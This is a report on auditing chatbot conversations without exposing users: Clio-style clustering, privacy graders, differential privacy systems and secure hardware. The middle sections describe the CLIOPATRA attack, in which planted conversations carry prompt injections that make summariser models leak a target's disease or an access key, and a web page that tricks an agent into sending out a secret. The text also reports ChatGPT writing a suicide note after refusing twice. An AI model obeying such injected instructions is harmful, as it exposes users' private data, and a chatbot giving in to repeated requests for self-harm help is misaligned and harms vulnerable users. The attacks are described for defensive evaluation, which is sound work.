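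Finally, a model grades each description from 1 to 5 for privacy, and the tool removes anything below 3. A grade of 3 means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. The scale measures how identifiable someone is, regardless of how sensitive the subject is. One example in the instructions, a summary of a user's severe suicidal thoughts, gets a 5, which is reasonable because many people have such thoughts. But the grader has only the description, so it can't account for what a particular reader already knows.

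In a test on 5,000 conversations, the grader judged that about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of Claude's answers contained private information. It gave every cluster description a 4 or a 5. These results depend on the grader's accuracy, which was 98% on 1,237 test examples. The researchers made the private examples by inserting invented details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into harmless descriptions, so the grader may still miss a leak that looks like an ordinary description.

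Running the tool on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $49. Researchers have already used Anthropic's data to study sensitive subjects. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might undermine users' control over their own lives. Automated screening narrowed 1,499,397 interactions recorded in December 2025 to 110,233, and nobody reviewed the raw text.

When Anthropic looks for people who break its rules, it runs the tool without the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. An audit of suicide conversations could reasonably use the tool with or without these protections, depending on whether anyone intends to contact the users. A deployer that calls such an audit privacy-preserving should say which protections it kept.

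### Minimum cluster size and k-anonymity

The rule against small clusters borrows from k-anonymity, the approach that Alphabet had wanted for Google's search data. In the formal version, which Latanya Sweeney set out in 2002, every combination of quasi-identifiers in a table must belong to at least k records. With k set at 5, a table could include a 41-year-old teacher from a certain county only if at least four other records showed the same age, job and county. (The k in k-means is unrelated. It stands for the number of clusters.)

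A minimum cluster size gives weaker protection than k-anonymity. The conversations in a cluster only have to be similar, so a detail from just one of them can still appear in the cluster's description. Even k-anonymity fails when everyone in a group shares the sensitive fact, such as when all of a town's fourth-grade teachers have reported violence at home.

Mehta (2026) points out in *CanaryBench* that a minimum of 25 conversations doesn't guarantee 25 people, since one person can have many conversations. Anthropic's tool also requires a minimum number of accounts, which solves the problem unless one person controls many accounts.

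A high minimum cluster size makes rare subjects harder to audit. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share held for conversations, a sample of 250,000 would contain 375 such conversations. With a minimum of 50, they could form at most seven clusters, and a failure that affected 30 people would never appear as its own cluster.

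Readers can sometimes work out a number that the tool has withheld. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% showed medium. The tool withholds the "high" category because it is too small, but every conversation must fall into one of the three categories, so readers can infer that exactly one user was highly frustrated.

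When a table hides one category's count, readers may be able to recover it by subtracting the other counts from the total. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it helps someone learn a fact about an identifiable person. That standard is fair for a table of user frustration levels. Subtraction would be riskier in a table of reports of violence by county, where a recovered count of one could confirm a husband's suspicion that his wife had reported violence. The original Clio did not allow analysis by geography, which prevents that disclosure. A deployer can also hide a second category. If the frustration table hid "medium" too, readers would learn only the combined count for the two hidden categories, for example 30 conversations.

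### Counting fixed categories

OpenAI's main usage studies avoid written descriptions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used language models to sort conversations into preset categories, then counted the results. The HBS AI Institute reports that the sample contained about 1.1 million conversations, which OpenAI had stripped of personal information, and that no one on the research team saw a message. According to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, the researchers also used a secure environment that ran only approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

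A classifier that can only choose among labels written beforehand can't put a name like Harlow Falls into a report, but it also can't reveal a problem that nobody thought of. An auditor whose labels are "gave a hotline number" and "discouraged self-harm" won't discover that the chatbot helps users write apologies to violent partners. Open-ended clustering might show this if it happened often enough.

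Preset categories can also be too broad to help. OpenAI (2026) publishes regular statistics called Signals, based on 100,000 ChatGPT messages a month. It leaves out users who gave an age under 18 and those who opted out of having their data used for training. It also adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy. OpenAI places messages about relationships and personal reflection under "Self-expression", together with greetings, games and role-play. Joanne's message would probably go there, or into "Practical Guidance" alongside tutoring and fitness advice. Readers can't learn anything about her from the figures, but they also can't learn whether ChatGPT helps people in her position.

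Auditors learn more from narrower labels. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 classifiers for signs such as loneliness, emotional dependence and the chatbot's use of pet names, and ran them on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text. To reduce computation, they applied most of the specific classifiers only when a related general one gave a positive result, so these specific classifiers would also miss any sign that the general one missed.

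Phang and colleagues stored only the labels, but linked them to internal user identifiers to follow people over time. This showed that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs, which totals alone would not have shown. It also created a record of which accounts showed signs of loneliness or dependence. Anyone at OpenAI who could match an identifier to its account could learn this about a named person without opening a conversation.

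Aggregate totals from fixed categories can also leak. Suppose a system publishes results only for groups of at least 100 users, and an attacker creates 99 accounts that all fall into the same rare category as one real person. The group now meets the minimum, and the attacker can subtract the 99 accounts from the total to see what is left. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that OpenAI's system is open in principle to this kind of attack, but does not test it.

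### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic began its pilot in February 2026 with three groups. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford studied how people divide work with Claude, and the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford studied how people feel while using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, is estimating how much time coding agents save. Anthropic already knew the groups and trusted them to tolerate the pilot's flaws.

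Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford received results from Claude.ai, and METR received results from the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic left out business customers. It limited the Claude Code sample to people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models, but describes no such limit for the Claude.ai samples. Many people in the Claude.ai samples may therefore have been notified only through a privacy policy.

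The researchers wrote the questions, called facets, but never ran the tool or saw any of Anthropic's conversations. They first tried the questions on WildChat, whose conversations are public, so that they could check the answers against the text. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final questions. Anthropic ran the analyses on its own servers, and its staff read every cluster description before handing over the results. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft.

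The agreements let Anthropic object to a draft on four grounds: user privacy, the company's confidential information, research accuracy, and information that could help people break its rules. Otherwise the researchers could publish what they liked. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its method. The accuracy ground is the most open to abuse, because only Anthropic can check a disputed finding against the conversations.

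Before sharing the results, Anthropic altered or removed a small share of the clusters.

| Study | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures omit one facet, which Anthropic withheld entirely because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. The company shared most of the clusters that revealed misuse but held back those that described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. It gave the researchers a brief reason for each change.

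This policy could conceal a serious problem in a suicide audit. In the log that Laura Reiley shared, ChatGPT wrote a suicide note after refusing twice. If many users had obtained notes by asking again, a cluster describing that pattern would be among the audit's most important findings, but the company might withhold it.

Early results suggest that outsiders can learn something useful under these rules. Anthropic reports that, in the Stanford study, more than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks to Claude, contrary to earlier research. The Oxford team found that people tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. Neither study examined responses to people in crisis, but researchers could use similar questions to learn whether users leave a conversation after Claude suggests outside help.

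### The privacy audit by Imperial College London

Anthropic also gave the finished clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, whose researchers had two weeks to try to identify users or cause any of the harms on Anthropic's list. An updated version of the list covers linking a named person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, exposing a small group, and revealing an organisation's secrets. Anthropic defines anonymous data using the European Data Protection Board's three draft criteria.

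The Imperial team did not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic left the cluster in because many unrelated people use the project. It plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat unusual phrases.

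The result is encouraging about the data that Anthropic released, but the company limited what the attacker could know. The attacker is a version of the UK's "motivated intruder", who has advanced AI models and anything a member of the public could reasonably obtain, but not the private knowledge a partner would have. Anthropic also assumed an outsider who works only from published results, so the audit didn't test what happens when someone interferes with the input conversations.

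### Descriptions that repeat what users wrote

Researchers can test for leaks by planting invented secrets, known as canaries, and checking whether they appear in the output. Mehta generated 3,000 short conversations on 24 topics and put canaries such as email addresses and phone numbers into about 60% of them. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting examples from it.

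At least one canary leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any, which is the better guide to how often a published report would expose somebody. Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked, or 2.8%, which is the better guide to one user's risk. Keyword summaries avoid these leaks because they don't copy sentences.

Mehta then dropped clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and ran software to remove anything that looked like an identifier. No canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell by 41%, from 54 to 32. The redaction probably prevented most of the leaks, because all 32 remaining clusters still contained canaries and nearly every cluster with canaries had leaked before. However, the software searched for patterns that matched the canaries, so this result is little evidence that it would catch secrets in an unexpected form.

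The 50 leaking clusters show why auditors should be careful about adding a few real examples to a report to make it more vivid. They can't be used to estimate the failure rate of Anthropic's tool, because it writes descriptions in its own words instead of quoting users.

### An attack with planted conversations

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could get a tool like Anthropic's Clio to reveal what one person had written. They built a local copy of Clio instead of attacking the live system. They loaded it with real conversations from WildChat and added invented medical conversations as targets, each containing a person's age, gender, symptoms and medical history. The attacker had to pick a disease in the target's medical history from a list of 47 diseases.

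Before any attack began, Claude 3 Haiku summarised 100 target conversations under Anthropic's instructions. Its answers included the disease in 49 cases, the person's gender in 53 and their age in 22. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the summaries. The instructions specifically ban names and contact details, and an auditor who studies addiction needs the answers to mention it, but the attack depends on such details remaining in the answers.

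The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and plants conversations likely to join the target's cluster. The planted text also contains prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to make the models that process it include the target's medical history in the cluster's description. The attacker plants one fewer conversation than the minimum cluster size, so the tool publishes the cluster only if another conversation joins it. If the minimum is 50 and the target's conversation joins, the other 49 all come from the attacker.

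The researchers ran the copy with models from the Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google), LLaMA (Meta) and Claude (Anthropic) families. In the cautious version of the attack, the attacker answered only when a published description matched the target and named a disease. In the other version, a language model read all the descriptions and guessed when it found nothing. Each test used 1,000 WildChat conversations and 100 targets.

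| Models in the local copy | Targets the cautious attacker answered for | Correct answers in that group | Correct answers when the attacker always guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65 | 64 | 81 |
| Gemma | 19 | 19 | 44 |
| LLaMA | 20 | 20 | 42 |
| Claude | 17 | 17 | 39 |

A model given only the age, gender and symptom, without the tool's output, guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time. The often-quoted maximum of 65% in the abstract is for the cautious attack on Qwen. The 81% is higher because it includes guesses, some of which would have been right without the tool's output. For Anthropic's users, the most informative figure in the table is 17%, because it measures how often the tool revealed the disease when it ran on Claude models.

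Success fell steeply as the dataset grew, because the planted conversations were less likely to join the target's cluster. In tests where the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious attack on Claude worked for 26% of targets when the dataset held 1,000 conversations, 8% when it held 10,000 and 2% when it held 100,000. The 2% figure comes from two people out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be well under 1% or as high as 7%. When the attacker gave an answer, it was still always right.

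The pilot's samples of 250,000 were larger than any in these tests, which suggests that attacks on them would succeed less often. An audit of sensitive conversations might be much more exposed. If a screening question reduced a large sample to a few hundred conversations about suicide, the clustering would run on a smaller dataset than any that Annamalai and colleagues attacked.

Clio's last safeguard, the privacy grader, flagged none of the descriptions when tested on 163 clusters from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the top grade of 5. The explanations it generated cited the lack of names or places and said that age and gender are common information. Each description probably did fit many people when taken alone. It revealed the target's disease only because the attacker knew the target and had supplied the rest of the cluster, which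 cannot be determined from the text.

A human reviewer might be suspicious of a cluster about a single patient, so the researchers also made a version that disguised the disease as part of an ordinary request for help with a paper. With Claude models, the disguised version worked for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the open version. They didn't test it on human reviewers.

The attack also worked on secrets that Clio's instructions were clearly meant to exclude. In a test with invented programming requests, the attacker recovered a 24-character access key from 56 of 100 conversations. These requests told the chatbot to reproduce the key exactly, which made the key more likely to remain after the first step.

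### Whether anyone could plant enough conversations

Anthropic says this type of attack is possible but too difficult to be worth the reward. The company publishes a study's sampling dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, cluster tightly enough to pass the minimum, and get past automated and human review.

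Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this argument because an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know the question in advance. METR's sample covered periods before and after the release of a Claude model to compare usage, and someone involved might have guessed the rough dates. Anthropic answers that researchers never run the tool themselves and that its staff would notice a malicious study design. But an insider could design an honest study and plant the conversations separately.

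The two sides also disagree about scale. Annamalai and colleagues write that an attacker might need to insert millions of conversations, and cite Anthropic's own report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors do this routinely. The original Clio paper contains evidence for both sides. Tamkin and colleagues found networks of automated accounts on Claude, so people clearly can create them in bulk. But Clio revealed these networks because the accounts were making similar requests, and planted conversations also have to be similar to work.

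Sampling makes it harder to plant conversations in a study, but someone with a network of automated accounts could probably still do it. If, to use invented figures, people had 100 million conversations with Claude during the study's window and Anthropic selected 250,000, each conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of selection. An attacker who wanted 49 planted conversations in the sample would need to create about 20,000.

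The target's conversation also has only a 1 in 400 chance of being selected, and the attacker can't change that. If the attack then works 2% of the time, as it did with 100,000 conversations, the overall chance of success is about 1 in 20,000. People who often return to a subject are more exposed. Someone who discussed an illness in 40 separate conversations would have about a 10% chance that at least one was selected.

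Anthropic therefore has the better argument when a stranger wants to use a large study to expose a particular person. Its case is weaker when the attacker would accept anyone's secrets, when the attacker is an insider, or when a deployer analyses every conversation on a rare subject instead of a random sample, as a suicide audit could easily do.

A test on the live system could settle much of this. Anthropic could create accounts for fictional users and have them discuss invented illnesses, then tell an outside team the study's question and dates and let it plant as many conversations as it could. Some of the fictional users' conversations should be included in the sample automatically, so that the test could measure leaks separately from the chance of being sampled. The staff who review the clusters shouldn't know about the test. Anthropic would also need to disclose what share of its traffic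 it samples and the minimum cluster size.

Such a test would need a large sample. If the attackers failed on all 300 fictional users in the sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 users. Anthropic would also have to repeat the test when it changed models, since a newer model might resist hidden instructions better or carry them out more skillfully.

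Annamalai and colleagues doubt that better filtering will ever be enough, because attackers can adapt to it. They have more confidence in differential privacy, and their attack was much less precise against Urania, a similar tool that uses it. Kairouz helped develop Urania, so the comparison is not neutral. Still, differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about one conversation, even if the attacker planted every other conversation in the cluster.

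## Differential privacy for counts and summaries

Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to what an organisation publishes. Suppose a deployer ran the same audit twice, once with Joanne's conversation and once without it. With enough noise, both runs would be about equally likely to produce any given result, so nobody could tell with confidence from the result whether she was in the data. This holds even if the reader knows everything else about her, so it also protects her when the reader is someone close to her, such as her husband.

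The European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity involves a similar comparison, but differential privacy quantifies it with the privacy budget, written ε (epsilon).

### The definition

The definition dates from 2006. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, state it for any "mechanism", meaning a procedure that uses some randomness to turn a dataset into a published result. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one has an extra record. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of results E:

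Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here e is about 2.718. Ignoring δ, an ε of 1 means that adding Joanne's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. An ε of 0.1 allows an increase of at most 11%. The same limits apply to removing her record, since either dataset can be x.

The limit also applies to what a reader can come to believe. Suppose Craig already suspects that Joanne's conversation is in the data. If δ is zero, this is the most that a published result could raise his suspicion:

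| ε | Starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

These are worst cases, and most readers would learn far less. But at an ε of 5 or more, differential privacy alone guarantees Joanne very little protection.

The other number, δ (delta), lets a mechanism break the limit with a small probability. δ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A program that publishes each conversation in full with a probability of 1 in 1,000 satisfies the definition with an ε of zero and a δ of 0.001, yet it would expose about 1,000 conversations out of a million. If δ were one in 100 million, the same program would almost certainly publish nothing.

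### Noise on a single count

The simplest way to meet the definition for a count is the Laplace mechanism. It adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, gives the scale of the noise, b, as:

b = Δ / ε

Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change the count. The curve drops by a factor of e for every distance b from its peak. Removing Joanne's data moves the peak by at most Δ, so it changes the likelihood of any published number by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε.

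Suppose an auditor has 1,000,000 conversations, of which software has flagged 1,500 for suicide risk. The deployer sets ε at 1 and counts at most 20 conversations from any user. The noise then has a scale of 20 and a standard deviation of about 28 (√2 times the scale), or 2% of the count. The published figure would fall between 1,440 and 1,560 about 95% of the time. That is accurate enough for most decisions about a suicide safeguard.

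Published counts are much less reliable for small groups. Suppose the chatbot wrote a suicide note after first refusing in 12 of the flagged conversations. Even if the deployer used the whole privacy budget on this one count, the added noise would make the published figure negative 27% of the time. A published figure of 12 would be more than half as likely if the true count were zero as it would be if the true count were 12.

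The deployer can make this finding usable by counting people instead of conversations. Each person then changes the count by at most one, so the noise scale falls from 20 to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.4. If the 12 conversations came from 12 people, the published figure would usually be within 3 of the true count. Safety audits can often count people, and should do so where possible.

A cap on contributions makes the total undercount the most frequent users, who may be in the most danger. With a cap of 20, for example, someone with 35 flagged conversations counts as 20. A high cap avoids this but requires more noise.

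Choosing the cap by looking at the data can leak information. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe an attacker who has planted nearly all the other records so that one person's record determines the cap. From the amount of noise in the result, the attacker can infer whether that person belongs to an embarrassing group. Google's system therefore estimates the cap with differential privacy, using a random portion of the data that it leaves out of the main count.

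### Repeated releases and repeat users

Privacy losses add up across published results, a rule called composition. If a deployer publishes one result with an ε of 1 and another with an ε of 2, the combined guarantee has an ε of 3. Counts of separate groups are an exception. If each user belongs to only one US state, the deployer can use the full privacy budget for every state's count. It has to split the budget between labels such as suicide and addiction, because one user can have both labels.

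Privacy losses add up across releases, a property called composition, so frequent reporting requires more noise in each release to stay within a fixed total ε. Suppose the deployer publishes a weekly count of conversations flagged for suicide, with about 1,500 each week and up to 20 from each user. If 52 releases split a total ε of 1 equally, each gets 1/52. The noise scale then rises to 1,040 and the standard deviation to about 1,470, nearly as large as the weekly count.

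Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, works better for repeated releases because the amount required grows with the square root of the number of releases. It needs a δ above zero. With δ at one in 100 million, the standard formula that Razeghi gives produces a weekly standard deviation of about 880, which is still more than half the count.

The deployer would do better to publish once a year. If it still allowed 20 conversations per user per week, the standard deviation would again be about 1,470, but the yearly total would be around 78,000, so the error would be under 2%. But a fault that appeared in January might not show up in the published figures until the following year.

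The guarantees described so far are user-level, meaning that they cover all of a user's conversations together. Conversation-level privacy covers each conversation separately. If Joanne had 20 conversations about Craig, a conversation-level ε of 1 would guarantee her only an ε of 20 for the whole set, which is no practical protection because e^20 is about 485 million.

Public descriptions sometimes blur this distinction. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) defines ε as a limit on any single user's influence, but in the technical paper on the same system, ε limits only the influence of any single conversation. Google's work on its Recorder app has a similar discrepancy. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) calls the guarantee "user-level", while Cheu and colleagues define the protected unit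 as one upload from a device. The two agree only if each user's device uploads once in the period the guarantee covers.

### Urania's written summaries

Like Anthropic Insights, Google's Urania describes groups of conversations, but its privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a language model following instructions.

In Urania, a model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and software turns the summary into an embedding. A differentially private version of k-means then produces noisy cluster centres. The system assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but never releases the assignments, because a list of members would show who was in the data.

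Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. If the noise lifts an empty cluster above the threshold, the software gives it random keywords, because leaving them blank would reveal that the cluster was empty.

For each remaining cluster, Urania samples some conversations and has a model choose up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. The limit of five has the same purpose as the cap of 20 in the suicide count. Urania then adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent words. In a separate call, a model writes the cluster's description from those words alone. An instruction hidden in a conversation, as in the CLIOPATRA attack, could influence which keywords the first model chose, but its text would never reach the model that writes the description.

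The keyword list can also compromise privacy, because a word that only one user typed could identify that user. A deployer can build the list from public conversations without using any of the privacy budget ε. It can also use some of that budget to draw words from the private conversations, keeping only words whose noisy counts exceed a threshold.

The last step is safe because of post-processing, the property that no calculation on a differentially private result can weaken its guarantee unless it goes back to the original data. Urania's total ε is therefore the sum of the ε used for clustering, sizes and keywords, plus any used for the keyword list.

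Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared its output with that of a simplified version of Clio that adds no noise. The totals below include 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania captured |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
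| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |
| None | No limit | 91% |

Even the "high" setting has an ε of 5, and it loses 92% of the topics. Much of the loss comes from the private clustering, which produced about 3,700 clusters at the loosest setting and only 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics disappeared. Rare topics seem the most likely to have been lost, since small clusters most often fall below the threshold.

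The surviving descriptions are often vague. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio described the conversation's cluster as "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania described its cluster as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". If the keyword list had no word for violence, Joanne's conversation could end up under a bland description such as family life. Adding such words to a public list would be an easy improvement.

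A language model that compared the two sets of summaries nevertheless chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both sets averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored them separately. Liu and colleagues suspect human judges would be more likely to notice the missing detail.

Knop and Liu's test for leaks is also inconclusive. They mixed one sensitive health conversation with 99 ordinary ones in half of 200 runs, then tried to detect its presence from the summaries. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. With 200 runs, a gap that small could easily be chance, so they overstate the result when they call it evidence of "significantly stronger protection". The mathematical guarantee supports their claim better, though ε was 21 in this test.

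### Measuring concepts chosen in advance

Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, replaces clusters with a list of concepts that the analyst fixes before accessing the private data. This lets an auditor compare a concept from year to year, which Urania's clusters don't allow because they change with the data.

Software gives each record at most one point, split among up to three concepts in the main tests. It totals the points for each concept, adds noise, and releases a "semantic plan" with the top ten concepts and their noisy totals. A language model writes a report from the plan, and a checker rejects any claim that the plan doesn't support. The checker can catch an invented comparison, but it can't detect whether the plan reflects the records accurately.

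DP-SPIN can also protect users instead of single records. It adds up each user's points and, if they exceed a limit, scales them down to fit. Suppose the limit is one point and Joanne has had 20 conversations, 19 of them about lesson plans. Her conversation about Craig would add only 0.05 of a point to the total for violence. A crisis audit could avoid this dilution by excluding ordinary conversations before scaling the points.

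Razeghi tested the system on consumer complaints and on reviews of beauty products and restaurants. Plans made by adding noise to every concept kept most of the points held by the true top ten, and nearly all of them with user-level protection on the two sets of reviews. A variant that first chose the ten concepts privately, then added noise only to their totals, did worse at small values of ε.

In a comparison at an ε of 1, an OpenAI model rated each system's reports from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to what that system had released. DP-SPIN averaged 4.67 to 5, and a Urania-style system that Razeghi built averaged 3.67 to 4. However, each average covers only three reports, and a count of fixed keywords scored 5 on all three datasets, so the comparison shows little advantage over simple counting.

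Razeghi also planted a rare concept and found that it seldom reached the plan. Suicide would be missed in the same way in general chatbot traffic, because a subject in 0.15% of conversations would never be among the ten most common. An auditor who uses the version that adds noise to every concept can publish the suicide total regardless of its rank. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the total already has noise added.

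### Synthetic tables and conversations

Auditors often need counts that combine facts, such as how many people who disclosed violence also received a warning about their phones. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) produces a table of invented conversation records for this purpose. The table roughly preserves the patterns in the real conversations, but no row describes a real one.

The analyst gives SHIP a set of questions, and a model identifies the attributes needed to answer them. SHIP then builds categories for each attribute in up to three levels of detail. It searches the private data for categories and keeps those that enough records share. A model also proposes categories from general knowledge, so SHIP can include subjects that too few conversations mention for the private search to find. Finally, software measures how often categories occur together, adds noise to the measurements,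 and generates a table that matches them.

On WildChat at an ε of 1, an AI agent with only SHIP's table answered 63% of the factual test questions correctly, compared with 6% with Urania's summaries. Chen and colleagues built SHIP for this task and acknowledge that their answer key, which, like SHIP, used three levels of categories, may favour it. SHIP's score was lower at an ε of 5 (53%) and 10 (59%), even though weaker privacy should improve accuracy, so something other than the noise was causing many of the errors.

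When Chen and colleagues used SHIP to study how conversations moved from one topic to another, the table overstated short sequences and failed to recover long ones, even at an ε of 10. Each long sequence is rare, although its individual topics may be common. Auditors would have the same problem measuring how often a chatbot refused a dangerous request twice and then complied. They could avoid it by having a model check each conversation for that exact pattern, then publishing a noisy count of the matches.

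A deployer could also generate whole synthetic conversations. One method is to train a language model on the private logs while limiting how much any one log can change the model and adding noise at each training step. The model can then generate any number of conversations without further privacy loss.

Such conversations are unlikely to preserve rare crisis exchanges well. If 12 conversations in a million follow a dangerous pattern, a proportional set of 100,000 would contain about one. The deployer could have the model generate more, but with so few real examples, partly obscured by noise, the model would fill in the details from other material. It might produce a convincing user in distress but a chatbot that responds more safely than the real one did, so the failure the auditor was looking for would be missing.

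The results for simpler releases give little reason for optimism about synthetic conversations, since Urania lost most topics at its strictest setting and DP-SPIN seldom reported a rare concept. Google's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) still listed synthetic data as future work. A deployer could test a generator by adding a known number of invented crisis exchanges to a public collection, then checking how many appear in its output and how often the chatbot fails in them. Until a generator passes such a test, its conversations may be useful for training reviewers or trying out software, but auditors shouldn't estimate failure rates from them.

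### Keeping the raw text from staff

Noise protects users from people who read the published results, but it doesn't stop an employee from opening the logs. Secure hardware called a trusted execution environment can prevent this by processing text in a protected part of a computer's processor and memory that even the machine's operator can't read.

The hardware also has to prove which program is running inside it. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes how the hardware computes a "fingerprint" of the software, which a user's device or an auditor can check against the expected program. Without this check, a deployer could promise to count topics but run a program that copied the text.

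Google uses such hardware to analyse transcripts from Recorder, an app for its Pixel phones. Only users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting take part. The phone encrypts each transcript and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it and the value of ε they must use. A key service, which also runs in secure hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, sorts the transcripts into topics, and another program adds noise to the totals. Google's staff receive only the noisy totals.

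Developers can change the question they put to the model at any time. Lagzdin and Ramage point out that even a question designed to single out one user would not expose that person, because the answer still goes through the noisy count. The policy also limits how many results a transcript can contribute to, and the key service tracks this number. Restarting the service to wipe its records would also destroy the decryption keys.

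Google publishes the code and a log of the approved programs so that outsiders can check them. Outsiders still have to trust the chip maker, which Cheu and colleagues assume is not colluding with Google. An operator might also learn something from the length of the encrypted files or how long the programs take to run, and Tandon notes known attacks on current hardware. The keys expire after a set time, but outsiders can't verify that deadline.

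Scale is another limit. Tandon reports that the system runs on ordinary processors and handles up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch. Models with more than 20 billion parameters, five times the size of the one in Recorder, remain difficult to run. A small model may recognise a business meeting but miss an indirect mention of suicide.

Recorder's transcripts also start out on the user's phone, whereas a chatbot company normally receives messages in readable form so that its model can answer them. Running the audit in secure hardware does little to protect Joanne's privacy if the same conversation is also stored in an ordinary database. The deployer would also have to run the chatbot itself in secure hardware or delete the other copies.

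Safety staff can't see a sealed chatbot's conversations either. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a partial solution called Private Safety Processing, for business customers whose prompts the company doesn't keep. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an automated review that can disclose only predefined safety signals. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites an Axios report that the scheme doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which someone like Joanne would most likely be using.

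Shiina and colleagues instead propose keeping text inside the secure hardware unless the system first records exactly what it will disclose, to whom and why, in a log the user can inspect. Their system, CORDE, added only 0.44% to the time an AI agent took on a set of test tasks.

This approach suits the investigation of a single failure, which differential privacy rules out by design. In a demonstration, a malicious web page tricked an agent into sending out a user's secret. The user found the disclosure in the log and complained. A second agent then examined the saved messages inside the secure hardware and reported the cause to the provider without repeating the secret.

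The log could be dangerous for Joanne, though, because Craig goes through her phone. If he saw an entry stating that the system had reported violence by a partner, he would learn what she had written. CORDE assumes that whoever logs in as the user is the user. A deployer that adopted it would need to let people hide or delay such entries.

### Harm to groups and the choice of ε

Differential privacy allows any conclusion that would hold without a particular person's data, even if it harms that person. Suppose an audit finds that 4% of night-shift nurses mention heavy drinking to a chatbot, compared with 1% of other users. If a hospital responds by testing its night staff for alcohol, a nurse who has never used a chatbot is affected as much as one whose conversation was in the audit. Adding more noise would prevent this only if it hid the finding, so someone has to consider before publication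 which groups a result could harm.

The definition of differential privacy doesn't set an acceptable ε, so a company can truthfully advertise differential privacy with an ε of 20. Deployers should publish ε and δ, state whether the guarantee covers a single conversation or all of a user's conversations, and give the total across all releases that use the same people's data. A weekly ε of 1 that resets each week can add up to 52 over a year for someone who uses the chatbot regularly.

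Crisis audits can often use a much stricter setting than these systems do. If a deployer published a single yearly count of the people its software had flagged, and the true number was 1,500, setting ε to 0.1 would add noise with a standard deviation of 14, under 1% of the count.

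## When people read the conversations

A yearly count of flagged users is only as accurate as the software that flags them. To check the software, someone has to read conversations, including some that it did not flag.

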